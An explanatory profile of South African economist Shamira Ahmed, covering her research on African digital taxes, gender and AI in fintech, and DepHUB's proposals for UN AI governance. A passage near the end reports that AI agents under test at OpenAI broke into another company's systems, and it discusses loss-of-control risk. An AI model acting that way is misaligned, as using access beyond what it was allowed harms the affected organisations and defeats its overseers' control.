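# Shamira Ahmed: Her Career and Her Views on African Data and AI Policy

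## How did Shamira Ahmed come to work on digital policy?

Shamira Ahmed is a South African economist who works on the rules for data, artificial intelligence (AI) and the digital economy in Africa. She founded and directs the Data Economy Policy Hub (DepHUB), a non-profit think tank in Johannesburg. She was previously a trade official and then a researcher at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, where she wrote about taxes on phone users, women's access to finance, and AI.

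Two terms recur in Ahmed's work. The data economy is the part of economic life in which collecting, trading and using data creates value. Data governance is the set of laws, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, share and use data, and how. Suppose a lender uses a borrower's record of airtime purchases to calculate her credit score. The score is worth money to the lender, so it belongs to the data economy. Data governance determines whether the phone company may share the record and whether the borrower may see or contest it.

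African governments began to work seriously on these questions around 2020. The African Union, the continent's intergovernmental body, had a digital strategy for 2020–2030 and was putting a continental free trade area into operation, and officials expected that both would require data to move across borders under compatible rules. The pandemic then sped up the move of public services and commerce online. African governments were also unhappy with their weak bargaining power, since they had largely been "standard takers" in the forums that set rules for the global data economy.

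### From trade economics to the price of data

Ahmed trained in economics. She took a BCom in economics and econometrics and an honours degree in international trade and finance at the University of Johannesburg, then a master's in international and development economics at the Australian National University on an Australia Awards scholarship. She has also worked as a research executive at a multinational market research firm, according to *Shamira Ahmed*, a profile by Krutham, a Sandton firm that lists her as an associate. By early 2020 she was an assistant director at South Africa's Department of Trade and Industry.

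Research ICT Africa hired Ahmed as a senior researcher in February 2020. The think tank studies digital policy and regulation across 20 African countries, and its director at the time, Alison Gillwald, was a former telecoms regulator (ITU, *Alison Gillwald*). Much of its evidence comes from After Access, a set of household surveys on phone ownership, internet use and what keeps people offline. According to the think tank's announcement, *Welcoming Shamira Ahmed*, she was to work with the pricing team on markets, competition and finance, and to cover the platform economy, digital work, online trade and the taxation of digital goods. AI was not among these topics, but it is included in a later biography from her time there, which the German research institute IÖW published for a workshop, along with urbanisation and "datafication", the turning of daily life into data that firms can analyse.

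South Africa went into lockdown soon after she arrived. Phone companies cut data prices and made some information sites free to visit, and banks promoted their apps. In *Three ways the lockdown highlights the importance of localised digital solutions* (2020), an article for Research ICT Africa, Ahmed objected that these measures helped people who were already connected. In the After Access survey, 83% of South Africans had a mobile phone, but fewer than half of those owners had a smartphone, and only 54% of South Africans had internet access. She proposed mobile money, which lets people pay each other using short codes on a basic phone. Only 8% of South Africans used it in 2017, while 60% had a bank account. Togo was already using it to send relief to informal workers when she wrote. She conceded that it would take an empirical study to show how much the lockdown measures had helped.

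### Taxing users or taxing platforms

Several governments were meanwhile deliberately making internet access more expensive. In July 2018 Uganda began charging 200 shillings (US$0.054) for each day a person used "over-the-top" services, which are apps such as WhatsApp and Facebook that run over a phone company's data network. In *COVID-19 exposes the contradictions of social media taxes in Africa*, Ahmed, Chinembiri and Govan-Vassen (2021) asked whether such charges made sense when the same governments relied on these apps for health messages. Their brief draws on published studies, laws and earlier surveys, and contains no new data. It covers Cameroon, which charged 200 CFA francs for every download of a foreign app; Tanzania, where a blogger's licence cost up to US$900; and Zambia, which had proposed a daily charge on internet calls but not yet imposed it. Benin dropped a similar plan after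 mass protests.

In the brief, Ahmed and colleagues' main economic argument is that excise duty is a poor fit for messaging. A "sin tax" suits goods, such as tobacco, that people keep buying when the price rises and whose use harms others. They argue that messaging meets neither condition, so taxing it drives people away from something useful.

Under Uganda's levy, someone who used WhatsApp every day owed 6,000 shillings a month, about US$1.62. That is 2.7% of income for a person living on US$2 a day and 0.27% for a person on US$20 a day, which makes the levy a regressive tax. The telecoms specialist Christoph Stork complained to Lirri, who was writing for the digital rights group CIPESA, that everyone pays the same amount, rich or poor. Users also had to pay for data, and one gigabyte already cost the average African user nearly 9% of monthly income, according to the Web Foundation's *How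 some African governments are keeping millions of citizens offline* (2018).

Internet use fell quickly. Nanfuka's *Social Media Tax Cuts Ugandan Internet Users by Five Million* reported figures from the Ugandan regulator showing that the share of the population online fell from 47.4%, or 18.5 million people, in June 2018 to 35% three months later. The number of subscribers paying the tax fell from 8 million in July to 6.8 million in September. The size of the fall in use is disputed. A loss of five million people would be 27% of users, but Analysys Mason's *Impact of taxation on social media in Africa* (2019) put the drop at 15.7%, and a study cited in The Economist's *African governments hope digital taxes will fill a budget hole* (2022) found a 13% cut in Twitter users. These estimates measure different things, but all show a decline.

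Revenue was worse. The finance ministry first projected up to 486 billion shillings a year by 2022, but had cut that to 284 billion by the end of July 2018, as Mwesigwa recounts for CIPESA. The tax raised 49.5 billion in 2018/19, or 17.4% of the target, according to New Vision's *Social media tax performs dismally in 2018/19*. If all 6.8 million people who paid in September had paid every day for a year, it would have raised about 496 billion. It raised a tenth of that, so most of them must have paid only on some days or stopped. The head of the revenue authority partly blamed Wi-Fi and virtual private networks, which hide what a phone is being used for. If she was right, some of the "lost" users were still online and avoiding the tax.

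The brief supports its claim that the levy failed to achieve its purpose, but not its claim that taxes of this kind "actually lowered domestic tax revenue" in Uganda. Missing a target by 80% does not mean total receipts fell. Showing that they fell would require a figure for the VAT and other duties the state lost when people bought less data, which the brief does not give.

Ahmed and her co-authors also describe the taxes as arguably a form of censorship, alongside surveillance and shutdowns, since many internet users are between 18 and 35, the group in which dissent is concentrated. Before Uganda's January 2021 election, the regulator ordered operators to block social media, and a complete four-day blackout followed. The brief's most practical proposal was for South Africa's import duty on smartphones to rise with the price of the phone, so that entry-level models would carry less of it.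 Customs classed phones as luxuries, so importing a smartphone added roughly 34% to its value.

A state can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there, so a platform can earn money from a country's users and owe nothing in that country. In November 2020, Ahmed and Gillwald (2020), in *Multifaceted challenges of digital taxation in Africa*, examined proposals from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to let states tax such firms where they generate revenue. They judged this far more rational than charging users for social networking and mobile money, but they also saw shortcomings in the OECD's plan and expected the gains to go to African countries that took part in the talks.

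The weak point is timing, because a levy that phone companies collect each day brings in cash now, while a global treaty may bring it in years later. The Economist reported that pandemic tax receipts in Africa fell by an average of 15% in the worst months, and governments there have long struggled to collect income tax. Onuoha and Gillwald (2022) acknowledge the delay in *Digital taxation*, Gillwald's follow-up with another colleague, writing that taxing digital income should be the most important basis "even if this is not immediately achievable". They thought African states might eventually get at least 15% from global firms that paid them nothing.

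### Missing data about women, and AI in finance

Ahmed moved into AI through AI4D, a project in which Research ICT Africa studied AI and development. In *An African perspective on gender and artificial intelligence needs African data*, Sey and Ahmed (2020) explain that algorithms learn from whatever records exist. Most traditional datasets leave out many women, and Africa had little or no data on digital access and skills broken down by gender. With these gaps, a government that buys an AI system cannot tell whether it works equally well for women and men. Sey and Ahmed asked policymakers to collect data on how AI systems perform for each group, fund research on gender, and check whether foreign findings apply locally. Their paper is a policy brief and reports no experiment. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, still cited it in *Data Curation and AI* (2026) on how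 training data shape an AI system.

The following June, she tried to supply some of the missing evidence. In *A Gender perspective on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Ahmed, 2021), she examined how AI was affecting, or might affect, women in the financial technology ("fintech") business in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana. She divided each country's market into start-ups, technical staff, banks, government and customers, and looked for gender gaps in each. She used company listings, existing surveys and interviews with executives, engineers and regulators.

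| | South Africa | Nigeria | Kenya | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fintech start-ups using AI | 15–20 | 20–25 | 10–15 | 5–10 |
| Women in their senior data and engineering posts | 0 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 0 |
| Owns a smartphone, men / women (%) | 60 / 43 | 26 / 19 | 38 / 28 | 34 / 23 |
| Has a bank account, men / women (%) | 58 / 56 | 47 / 28 | 86 / 78 | 62 / 54 |
| Uses mobile money, men / women (%) | 19 / 25 | 7 / 4 | 77 / 78 | 44 / 42 |

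The smartphone gap is wide everywhere, but women used mobile money slightly more than men in Kenya and clearly more in South Africa. This fits poorly with the paper's general statement that women are the underserved group. It does fit Ahmed's argument from the year before that a service that works on a basic phone reaches people whom apps miss.

Ahmed's worry about AI is specific to lending. A credit model can still disadvantage women after applicants' sex is removed from its data, because other variables correlate with sex and past lending records reflect the decisions of loan officers who turned women down. If the model is also too complex to explain, the bank cannot tell a woman why it rejected her, so she cannot challenge the decision or learn what to change. Ahmed also accepts that a well-built model might approve a woman whom a prejudiced loan officer would have refused.

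The study could not establish which of the two was happening. The start-ups mostly used AI for chatbots, repetitive paperwork and fraud checks, and AI lending was still at an early stage. Few experts were available to interview and most were men, as Ahmed notes among the limitations. She also left out mobile operators and the big technology companies, a serious omission in countries where phone companies run much of the payment system. Her conclusion that AI is "likely to learn existing behaviour" and amplify it is therefore a forecast based on evidence from richer countries and on local gaps in staffing and access. The paper is useful for describing those gaps. None of the four countries had a national AI strategy at the time, though all had data protection rules.

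Ahmed and Gillwald worked together again on an August 2020 brief, *Smart Townships will Build Smarter Cities* (abstract on Africa Portal, an online library of policy research). Townships are the settlements on the edges of South African cities to which the apartheid state forcibly moved non-white people. Drawing on existing studies, the brief argues that badly planned "smart city" schemes in developing countries deepen inequality and spatial segregation. Many smaller municipalities have no capacity to run digital services, so Ahmed and Gillwald want national government to direct the effort and spread it evenly, with public internet access for everyone. Gillwald later used the phrase "smart townships" in a Research ICT Africa podcast, *‘Smart’ cities in the Global South*.

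### The African Union's Data Policy Framework

The largest project linked to Ahmed's years at Research ICT Africa is the Data Policy Framework, which the African Union's Executive Council endorsed in February 2022. It is a set of recommendations that each state has to turn into its own laws and institutions. Under the framework, states should set up independent data protection authorities, build national data systems on open standards, and let people move their data between providers, so that a gig worker, for example, can change platforms. For the continent, the framework proposes a mechanism for moving data across borders and a common way of classifying data by how private or sensitive it is. Governments should also align tax, trade and competition policy so that raising revenue does not distort local markets.

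Her biographies credit her with contributing to the framework, but its acknowledgements do not name her. They list 24 outside contributors, from bodies such as the World Bank and the African Development Bank. They thank Research ICT Africa only as an institution, alongside the German development agency GIZ, for "financial and technical support". No one from the think tank is named, so her absence is weak evidence about whether she contributed.

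The framework's wording is better evidence of Ahmed's involvement. Her fintech paper of June 2021 opens with a list of what a digital economy needs, including "efficient broadband network coverage, reliable energy supply" and "foundational digital infrastructure" (FDI), which she defines as digital identity, interoperable trustworthy payments and open data sharing. Eight months later, nearly the same list appeared in the framework's recommendations, in the same order and with the same unusual abbreviation (most economists use FDI to mean foreign direct investment). Either she worked on that passage or she and its drafters drew on a shared text. She quite plausibly had some part in the work, but the similarity doesn't show how large it was.

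No public source gives the date she left. Africa Portal's *Shamira Ahmed* lists seven Research ICT Africa publications under her name. The last is a working paper on digital labour dated 8 December 2021. Her next known post is director of DepHUB.

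## What is the Data Economy Policy Hub, and what has it proposed?

DepHUB, Ahmed's Johannesburg think tank, is a registered non-profit. It offers market research, policy analysis, training and advice on the digital economy, according to *Data Economy Policy Hub (DepHUB)*, a profile from the electronic government conference series ICEGOV. DepHUB's stated aim is to do research and help shape policies that use data and new technology to develop sub-Saharan Africa.

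DepHUB probably began around 2022, though its public profiles do not give a founding date. Research ICT Africa was still publishing Ahmed's work that year, and the 2022 World Science Forum listed her as DepHUB's executive director. She could have registered it earlier. The profiles also list no funder and no employee besides Ahmed, so it is unclear whether DepHUB relies on grants or advisory fees, and how many people work there.

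DepHUB describes itself as South Africa's "first independent think-tank founded by an indigenous African woman", but the wording and scope of the claim vary between sources. In her World Science Forum profile, Ahmed wrote "a black woman" and limited the claim to non-profit think tanks specialising in digital regulation, AI policy and related research. Her entry in the Internet Society's *2023 Mid Career Fellows* has a similar limit. A biography from the LAS Art Foundation, an arts organisation in Berlin, omits this limit and calls DepHUB the country's first independent think tank of any kind founded by an Indigenous woman. The narrow versions are easier to believe, since few think tanks work on data policy. Confirming the broad one would mean checking who founded every earlier South African think tank, and none of the organisations that repeat it mentions doing this.

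### Circular economy work and partnerships

Ahmed also founded the AI for Circularity Exchange (AI4CE), a platform for debate about AI and the circular economy. In a circular economy, people repair, reuse and recycle goods so that the materials stay in use. Research ICT Africa's *Artificial intelligence and the circular economy in Africa* (2022) contrasts this with the "take, waste, and dispose system", in which firms extract materials and sell goods that customers later throw away. AI might help by, for instance, sorting waste or predicting when a machine needs a new part. In *Beneficial artificial intelligence (AI) and sustainable development through circularity*, Ahmed (2022) called combining AI with the circular economy a "largely untapped" opportunity for Africa. According to her OECD event biography, AI4CE's purpose is a just "twin transition", a joint shift to a greener and more digital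 economy. The biographies list no AI4CE events or publications.

DepHUB had a small part in founding the South African AI Association (SAAIA), an industry body that promotes responsible AI. Nick Bradshaw founded the association, and the AI Media Group, a trade-show and publishing firm, administers it. The ten objectives that AI Expo Africa published for the association include representing the industry, bringing buyers and suppliers together, and promoting debate on ethics and regulation. Ahmed's biographies call her or DepHUB a "founding partner". Press Portal's *South Africa launches Artificial Intelligence Industry Association* lists DepHUB on the founding advisory board with 14 other organisations. AI Expo Africa's *The South African Artificial Intelligence Industry Association Launches in Pretoria* has a longer list of 23 partners and board members, without separating the two, that includes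 Google and the national communications department.

In May 2023 DepHUB joined Partnership on AI, an international non-profit coalition that works on responsible AI, along with Fairly AI and The Future Society. Later that year the coalition had 114 partners in 18 countries, according to its *PAI Welcomes New Global Partners*. It still listed DepHUB in 2026. Membership gives a small think tank contacts and some visibility, but it is weak evidence of influence over what the coalition does.

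DepHUB has since become chair of a European advisory group on digital development, and in 2025 Ahmed co-authored a UNESCO brief on quantum technology. DepHUB's own programme is clearest in a document from early 2023.

### The submission to the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact (GDC) is a United Nations agreement on digital cooperation, which member states adopted in September 2024. Before that, the UN invited outside organisations to propose what it should contain. DepHUB's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* came out of open online dialogues between 22 February and 9 March 2023, with people from several sectors across Africa. The dialogues covered only a short period, and DepHUB does not say how many people took part or from which countries, so they are a weak basis for what it calls "collective African voices".

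The three signatories were Maha Jouini, who signed for the African Center for AI and Digital Technology in Mauritania, Angella Ndaka, for the Centre for African Epistemic Justice in Kenya, and Michael Zimba, for the African Union's High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies. Ahmed did not sign, and DepHUB credits the drafting to "various contributors", so it would be wrong to treat every sentence as hers.

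DepHUB mainly asked for an "unsiloed" approach to responsible AI, its term for AI that is fair, transparent, private, safe for people and explainable. The UN's consultation had separate headings for human rights online, data protection, AI regulation and the digital commons, and DepHUB argued that AI raises issues under all of them. For example, a lender that scores borrowers with AI handles personal data and may discriminate, so rules written under one heading would cover only part of the problem.

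The first of its four principles is collaborative governance across borders. According to DepHUB, low- and middle-income countries, most of them African, "operate from relative weakness" in international talks. DepHUB therefore wanted them to get formal help, including money and training. It also wanted civil society and industry to have a say alongside governments. African governments were already making a similar complaint about the data economy, that they were "standard takers".

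The second principle, sustainable digital development, ties AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals on matters such as poverty, health and the environment. It also covers the damage digital technology can do, including emissions, resource use and climate misinformation. DepHUB asks whether the computing infrastructure behind AI is itself sustainable. Returning to AI4CE's theme, it calls for investment in a "just digital circular economy".

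The third principle, "just public data value creation", is DepHUB's own phrase. DepHUB starts from the premise that data has value only when somebody uses it to make a decision. People missing from the records tend to miss the benefit. For example, if a health ministry plans clinics from phone data, villages with few phones may get fewer clinics. Creating value justly then means collecting and sharing good data in ways that protect people's privacy, serve the public and reduce such inequalities.

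DepHUB wants data to be a digital public good for this purpose. Digital public goods are open software, data, AI models, standards and content that anyone may use and adapt. DepHUB asks for them to be open to all "with no barriers to entry", and it also asks for privacy. These two demands are easy to reconcile for climate and environmental data, its one specific example, but hard to reconcile for personal data such as medical records. Someone would have to decide who gets access to personal data, on what terms and after what anonymisation, and DepHUB leaves that to future guidelines.

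The fourth principle is that AI ethics should be human-centred and multicultural. DepHUB lists familiar requirements such as accountability, fairness and respect for dignity, and adds that cultures differ in their values and that global discussion should look beyond the "current dominant normative framework". It gives no case in which an African value would lead to a different rule, and no way to settle a conflict between a local norm and a human right, so it is hard to know what a regulator would do differently.

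### A world institution, and who would pay for it

DepHUB turned the principles into five actions. The most ambitious is a World Data and RAI Governance Institution, a multilateral body that would reflect "contemporary geopolitical realities". It would deal with threats from new technologies, growing wealth gaps, the power of non-state actors and competition between states, and make the world's overlapping digital rules more coherent.

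Alongside it, DepHUB proposed a Global RAI Governance Inclusive Framework, in which states, companies and standards bodies would work out norms, technical standards and legal rules together. Countries that signed up would receive funding and training and could adapt good practice to their own conditions. The OECD-led forum for international tax negotiations is also called the Inclusive Framework, and Ahmed had written about the OECD's tax proposals at Research ICT Africa. DepHUB does not draw the comparison, but it is useful because the OECD-led forum has a defined membership and a specific set of tax rules to agree on.

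DepHUB's framework refers to "signatories", which implies that states would sign something, but DepHUB does not say whether it would bind them. It also does not say whether a treaty or a UN resolution would create the "representative" institution it proposes, how members would vote, or whether the institution could inspect companies, issue rules or punish violations. Nor does it explain how the institution would share work with UN agencies already working on AI, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. "Representative" could mean one vote per state, seats by region or something else, and that choice would matter to African governments.

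Two other proposed actions are closer to general aims. In the first, DepHUB calls for alliances and investment in green digital infrastructure, and backs a separate submission by the Coalition for Digital Environmental Sustainability, of which it is a member. In the second, on digital public goods, it calls for code that is open to public inspection, technical standards that match across countries, and a framework for deciding how to treat various kinds of data as public goods.

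The fifth action, on funding, is the weakest. DepHUB suggests that the new institution could develop "decentralized" sources such as crowdfunding, micropayments and payments for ecosystem services, which go to people who look after a forest or wetland that benefits others. It also lists grants, loans, venture capital and public-private partnerships. Crowdfunding relies on voluntary contributions, and payments for ecosystem services need a buyer. Venture capital investors expect a return, which training regulators in a poor country would rarely provide. DepHUB gives no budget and does not ask any government or company to contribute a set amount, so even the institution's staff have no identified source of pay.

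DepHUB called its proposals "concrete action items", but they are vague about powers and money. Some vagueness is fair in a short consultation document, and negotiators would have had to settle most of these points anyway.

### What the UN created instead

The final compact has five objectives: closing digital divides, widening the benefits of the digital economy, protecting rights and safety online, improving data governance, and governing AI internationally. Much of this overlaps with DepHUB's submission. For example, the compact's list of digital public goods, as TechCentral reported it, has the same five items as DepHUB's 2023 list.

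That match is not evidence of DepHUB's influence, because both texts repeat a list that the UN Secretary-General had already used in a 2020 roadmap on digital cooperation. Terms DepHUB coined would be better evidence, but the resolution that set up the UN's new AI bodies mentions neither "just public data value creation" nor the institution DepHUB proposed.

The compact committed states to two such bodies, a scientific panel and a global dialogue. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. Both bodies are modest compared with DepHUB's proposals.

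| | DepHUB's submission, 2023 | UN panel and dialogue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main body | A permanent world institution for data and AI | A 40-member scientific panel and an annual meeting of up to two days |
| Rules | A framework for norms, standards and law | "Non-prescriptive" reports and summaries by the meeting's co-chairs |
| Who takes part | States, companies, civil society, standards bodies | Experts serving in a personal capacity on the panel; governments and other stakeholders in the dialogue |
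| Money | Crowdfunding, grants, loans, investment | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
| Scope | Data and AI together; no stated exclusion of military uses | Non-military AI |

The panel assesses research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and presents a yearly report to the dialogue. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the dialogue as a discussion forum. The Assembly gave it seven topics, from human rights to open-source models. If each of the UN's 193 member states spoke for five minutes, the speeches would take about 16 hours, or two working days. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can regulate a company.

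The UN also kept data largely separate from AI. The compact assigned data governance to a working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, so the single institution DepHUB wanted for both does not exist. DepHUB had a reasonable case, since an AI system's behaviour depends heavily on the data its developers use. But a single body would have had to handle disputes over privacy, trade and security at once, and states might never have agreed to it.

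The UN partly met DepHUB's requests on representation. One of the panel's two co-chairs must come from a developing country, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the selection must take geography and gender into account. But the UN left much of the remedy for poorer countries' weakness, which was central to DepHUB's argument, to voluntary support. Financing was a key point of discussion throughout the negotiations, according to the South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), and Alison Gillwald, Ahmed's former director at Research ICT Africa, criticised the removal of a solidarity fund for infrastructure from the final text. The 2025 resolution only encourages donors to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel.

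Both bodies are now operating. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reports that states formally launched the dialogue on 25 September 2025. They held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to implementation and to narrow the digital divide. DepHUB and many others had asked for much the same three years earlier. The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, could go a little further, because its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the compact during the session that opens in September 2027.

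The scientific panel has focused much more than DepHUB did on AI that people cannot control. DepHUB mentions existential risk, usually understood as a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, once, when it writes that cooperation is crucial for addressing "existing intersectional inequities and existential risk that can be exacerbated by" AI if there are no guardrails. This wording implies that AI makes an existing danger worse, but DepHUB does not say which danger. None of its five actions specifically aims to prevent a catastrophe, although the proposed institution would deal with "threats from frontier and emerging technologies".

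By contrast, the central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said that science offers no guarantee against catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether the AI acts alone or people misuse it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel examined how AI agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems, and suggested in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That strengthens the case for some kind of international body, but one built for this purpose would need powers to test and stop AI systems, and DepHUB proposed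 no such powers.

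## What has she done in fellowships and expert groups?

In 2023, Ahmed began two fellowships, became chair of an EU advisory group, and took on a drafting role in a UN forum's network on AI.

### Two fellowships

The Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, chose her for its 2023 Mid-Career Fellowship. The 15 fellows included a policy manager at Meta, an engineer at Intel and a teacher of blind children in Uganda. The Internet Society lists the Oxford Internet Institute, Sciences Po and the internet governance scholar Laura DeNardis among the programme's partners. The fellowship page has a short biography of each fellow but lists no projects or papers, so the fellowship is evidence of training and contacts rather than research.

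Ahmed's second fellowship, longer than the first, was at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence. Its School of Transnational Governance hosts officials, activists and analysts, who each work on a policy problem of their own. Ahmed's later biographies call her a "2024" Policy Leader Fellow, but EUI's *Policy Leader Fellows 2023-24* lists her term as 1 September 2023 to 30 June 2024. She planned to study how countries can govern data together, focusing on the digital trade rules of the African Continental Free Trade Area, a subject close to her earlier work.

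It is unclear what she produced in the ten months. A later biography from the LAS Art Foundation describes her focus at the EUI more broadly, as internet governance, the geopolitics of technology and digital inequality. It lists three publications she worked on, none about African trade.

### Chairing a European advisory group

The Digital for Development (D4D) Hub is a platform through which the EU and its member states coordinate digital projects with partner countries. It has one advisory group for companies and another for civil society and academia. In late 2023 the Hub announced that the think tank DepHUB, represented by Ahmed, would chair the civil society and academia group. The seat formally belongs to DepHUB, and the Hub's secretariat filled it through an open call for volunteers. DepHUB had no co-chair, while the companies' group got three regional chairs, including the telecoms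 firm Telefónica for Latin America.

The group can advise the Hub on digital policies and programmes and share its members' expertise. Its chair helps set the group's priorities and work plan, and speaks for it in meetings with the Hub and its members. The Hub's announcement does not give the group or its chair the power to approve or block projects or to spend money. Ahmed's biographies do not name a programme that the group changed.

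She may still be chair. The LAS Art Foundation's biography, which is undated but mentions work from 2025, says that she "serves as the inaugural Global Chair". The Hub's announcement uses neither "inaugural" nor "global", and it doesn't say how long the term is.

### AI and the environment: the 2023 report

Ahmed's best-documented expert work is for the Policy Network on AI (PNAI), an open working group hosted by the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The IGF is a yearly UN meeting, first held in 2006, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss internet policy without negotiating treaties. Participants at the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa suggested a network on AI, and the PNAI began work in May 2023. Anyone can join its calls. Volunteers pick the topics, write drafts in small teams and circulate them for comment.

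The network's first report was the Internet Governance Forum's *Strengthening multi-stakeholder approach to global AI governance* (2023). Ahmed led the drafting of its chapter on the environment, "Governing AI for a just twin transition", with five co-authors based in Malaysia, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Benin.

Ahmed and her co-authors begin with the conflict between AI's benefits for the environment and the harm it can do. AI can, for instance, predict climate patterns or generate synthetic data for conservation research. But large models use a great deal of energy, and mining the minerals in their hardware can damage ecosystems and violate human rights. The co-authors expect rich countries to gain most, because those countries already have the skills and resources. Poorer countries face an "AI divide", a gap in the ability to build, use and profit from AI, and are often more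 exposed to environmental harm. In a just twin transition, poorer countries would share in the benefits as well as the costs.

Data governance matters here because a model needs good local records, such as those on soil, rainfall and harvests, to make useful forecasts for farmers. Governments also need data on AI's own use of energy and materials to tell whether it does more good than harm. According to the chapter, such data are hard to collect because the technology keeps changing and many countries' data systems work poorly.

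Their better case study comes from southern Malawi, where Shahrzad Gholami, Erwin Knippenberg, James Campbell and others used machine learning on household survey data to predict which communities would run short of food. The best predictors were where a household lived and how well off it said it was. That is encouraging for places with few records, since both are easy to ask about. The chapter gives no accuracy figure, though, and does not say whether any household got help because of a forecast. It also warns that precision farming, which uses data to adjust water and fertiliser field by field, could favour large single-crop farms and tie smallholders to one technology supplier.

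The other case study, on two Indian government apps, is weaker. India Quake sends earthquake alerts, and Sagar Vani sends ocean forecasts and warnings. The case study is meant to be about climate disasters, which earthquakes are not. It mostly lists features and ways of sending messages, with little on what the AI does and no figures for users or lives saved. The chapter's claim that its examples "have made a significant impact" therefore goes well beyond its evidence.

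### What a decolonial approach would change

Ahmed and her co-authors call for a "decolonial informed approach". They say that colonialism and racism produced today's unequal distribution of power, and that climate policy will fail if it ignores this. They want fair access to valuable datasets when data cross borders, particularly where outsiders have a history of extracting resources at local people's expense. They also want "less predatory" loans and investment, and a real say for poorer countries over technical standards in international bodies.

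Much of the chapter's advice, such as training data scientists, running data centres on renewable energy and including women in decisions, is sensible whatever one thinks about colonial history. The decolonial argument matters more in deciding who controls a resource and who profits from it, but the chapter is vague on this. It does not define a predatory loan. It recommends making environmental data open, but the companies with the most computing power can do the most with open data, so openness alone could widen the AI divide.

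The Malawi study would have been a good test of decolonial analysis because its household data came from a programme of the US aid agency USAID and the charity Catholic Relief Services. Such an analysis might have covered who holds the records now, whether the families can see them and who may build products from them, but the chapter doesn't discuss these questions.

The chapter's most enforceable recommendation is for governments to require monitoring and reporting of the environmental impact of AI and data operations. A state could do this on its own, but many of the countries the chapter is meant to help get their AI from data centres abroad and would have few operators to regulate.

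Ahmed made the same case when the network presented the report at the IGF meeting in Kyoto in October 2023. According to Digital Watch's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an automatic summary that carries a warning about its accuracy, she argued for a decolonial approach to power imbalances in AI and for a just green and digital transition. Another speaker, listed only as Jose, gave more concrete examples, including the tech industry's interest in Bolivian lithium and the harm illegal gold mining does to an Indigenous people in the Brazilian Amazon.

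### The generative AI value chain: the 2024 report

The network set up four teams in April 2024, and Ahmed and Mohd Asyraf Zulkifley of the National University of Malaysia led the one on the environment. Their chapter is part of *The AI Governance We Want* (Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez et al., 2024), which also covers legal liability, labour and how different countries' AI rules can work together.

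Ahmed and Zulkifley's team moved from AI in general to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They argue that policymakers focus too much on energy efficiency and should look at the whole value chain. The chain runs from computer hardware and cloud platforms to foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on), then to the tools for distributing and running models, and finally to applications. Each stage uses resources and adds to emissions.

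If a bank in Accra added a chatbot that runs in a European data centre, the bank's own electricity bill would hardly change. The emissions would arise where miners dig up the metals, factories make the chips and the data centre draws its power, and discarded equipment might end up in yet another country. A rule about the bank's energy use would miss nearly all of this, and a more efficient chip would still require mining and eventually become waste.

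The team lists four obstacles to measuring the total:

- Developers keep retraining their models on huge and varied datasets, so an assessment soon goes out of date.
- Few policies cover how to measure AI's energy use, emissions and electronic waste.
- The companies in the chain work under different countries' environmental standards.
- The data may leave out some ecosystems and communities, which would skew the result.

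This argument is stronger than the one in 2023 because it explains why the existing figures are inadequate. One doubtful step is the team's claim that generative AI needs its own approach to governance because it aims at creativity, while older AI aimed at accuracy and efficiency. That difference may matter for copyright or misinformation, but a data centre's emissions depend on how much computing it does and where its power comes from, regardless of the kind of output.

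They first recommend that governments and international organisations create standard measures covering the whole chain. In the report's summary, they propose no unit, deadline or limit. They also want foreign aid to pay for sustainable AI infrastructure, local expertise and open-source tools in low- and middle-income countries. Finally, they want policies that promote reusing and recycling hardware, a theme Ahmed brought from her work on the circular economy.

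The decolonial argument reappears as "decolonial socio-technical foresight". Countries of the Global Majority, where most people live, would work out what future they want from AI and plan for it instead of adopting plans made elsewhere. This version is more practical than the one from 2023 because a planning ministry could run such an exercise, but many of these ministries lack the money and computing power to carry out the plan.

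The network discussed the report in Riyadh on 17 December 2024, at a main session of that year's IGF.

### A network without a budget

Ahmed opened the network's session at the next forum, in Lillestrøm, Norway, on 25 June 2025. She used her short speech more to introduce the network than to argue about policy. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Global AI Governance* (2025), she says the network takes up problems "often avoided in many other AI governance forums" and lists human dignity, justice, mental well-being and environmental protection. She also went through the two reports and invited the audience to join.

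In the discussion afterwards, William Bird of the campaign group Media Monitoring Africa wanted African states to act together and tax multinational technology companies. Ahmed had studied similar platform taxes at Research ICT Africa. Kossi Amessin, from Benin, asked how African laboratories could train AI when the continent's data are stored in data centres elsewhere. The session's official record, *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance* (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025), also includes complaints that visas, travel costs and language keep people from poorer countries out of such meetings.

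In the Internet Governance Forum's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025), the network turned to its own future. Its main recommendation is to make the network a permanent, year-round part of the IGF with steady resources. Other proposals include:

- two "regional leads" for each part of the world, starting with a pilot in 2026;
- mentors for newcomers, especially from the poorest countries and small islands;
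- yearly figures on who contributes, to show whether one region or type of organisation dominates;
- checklists and toolkits that members can use in their own countries.

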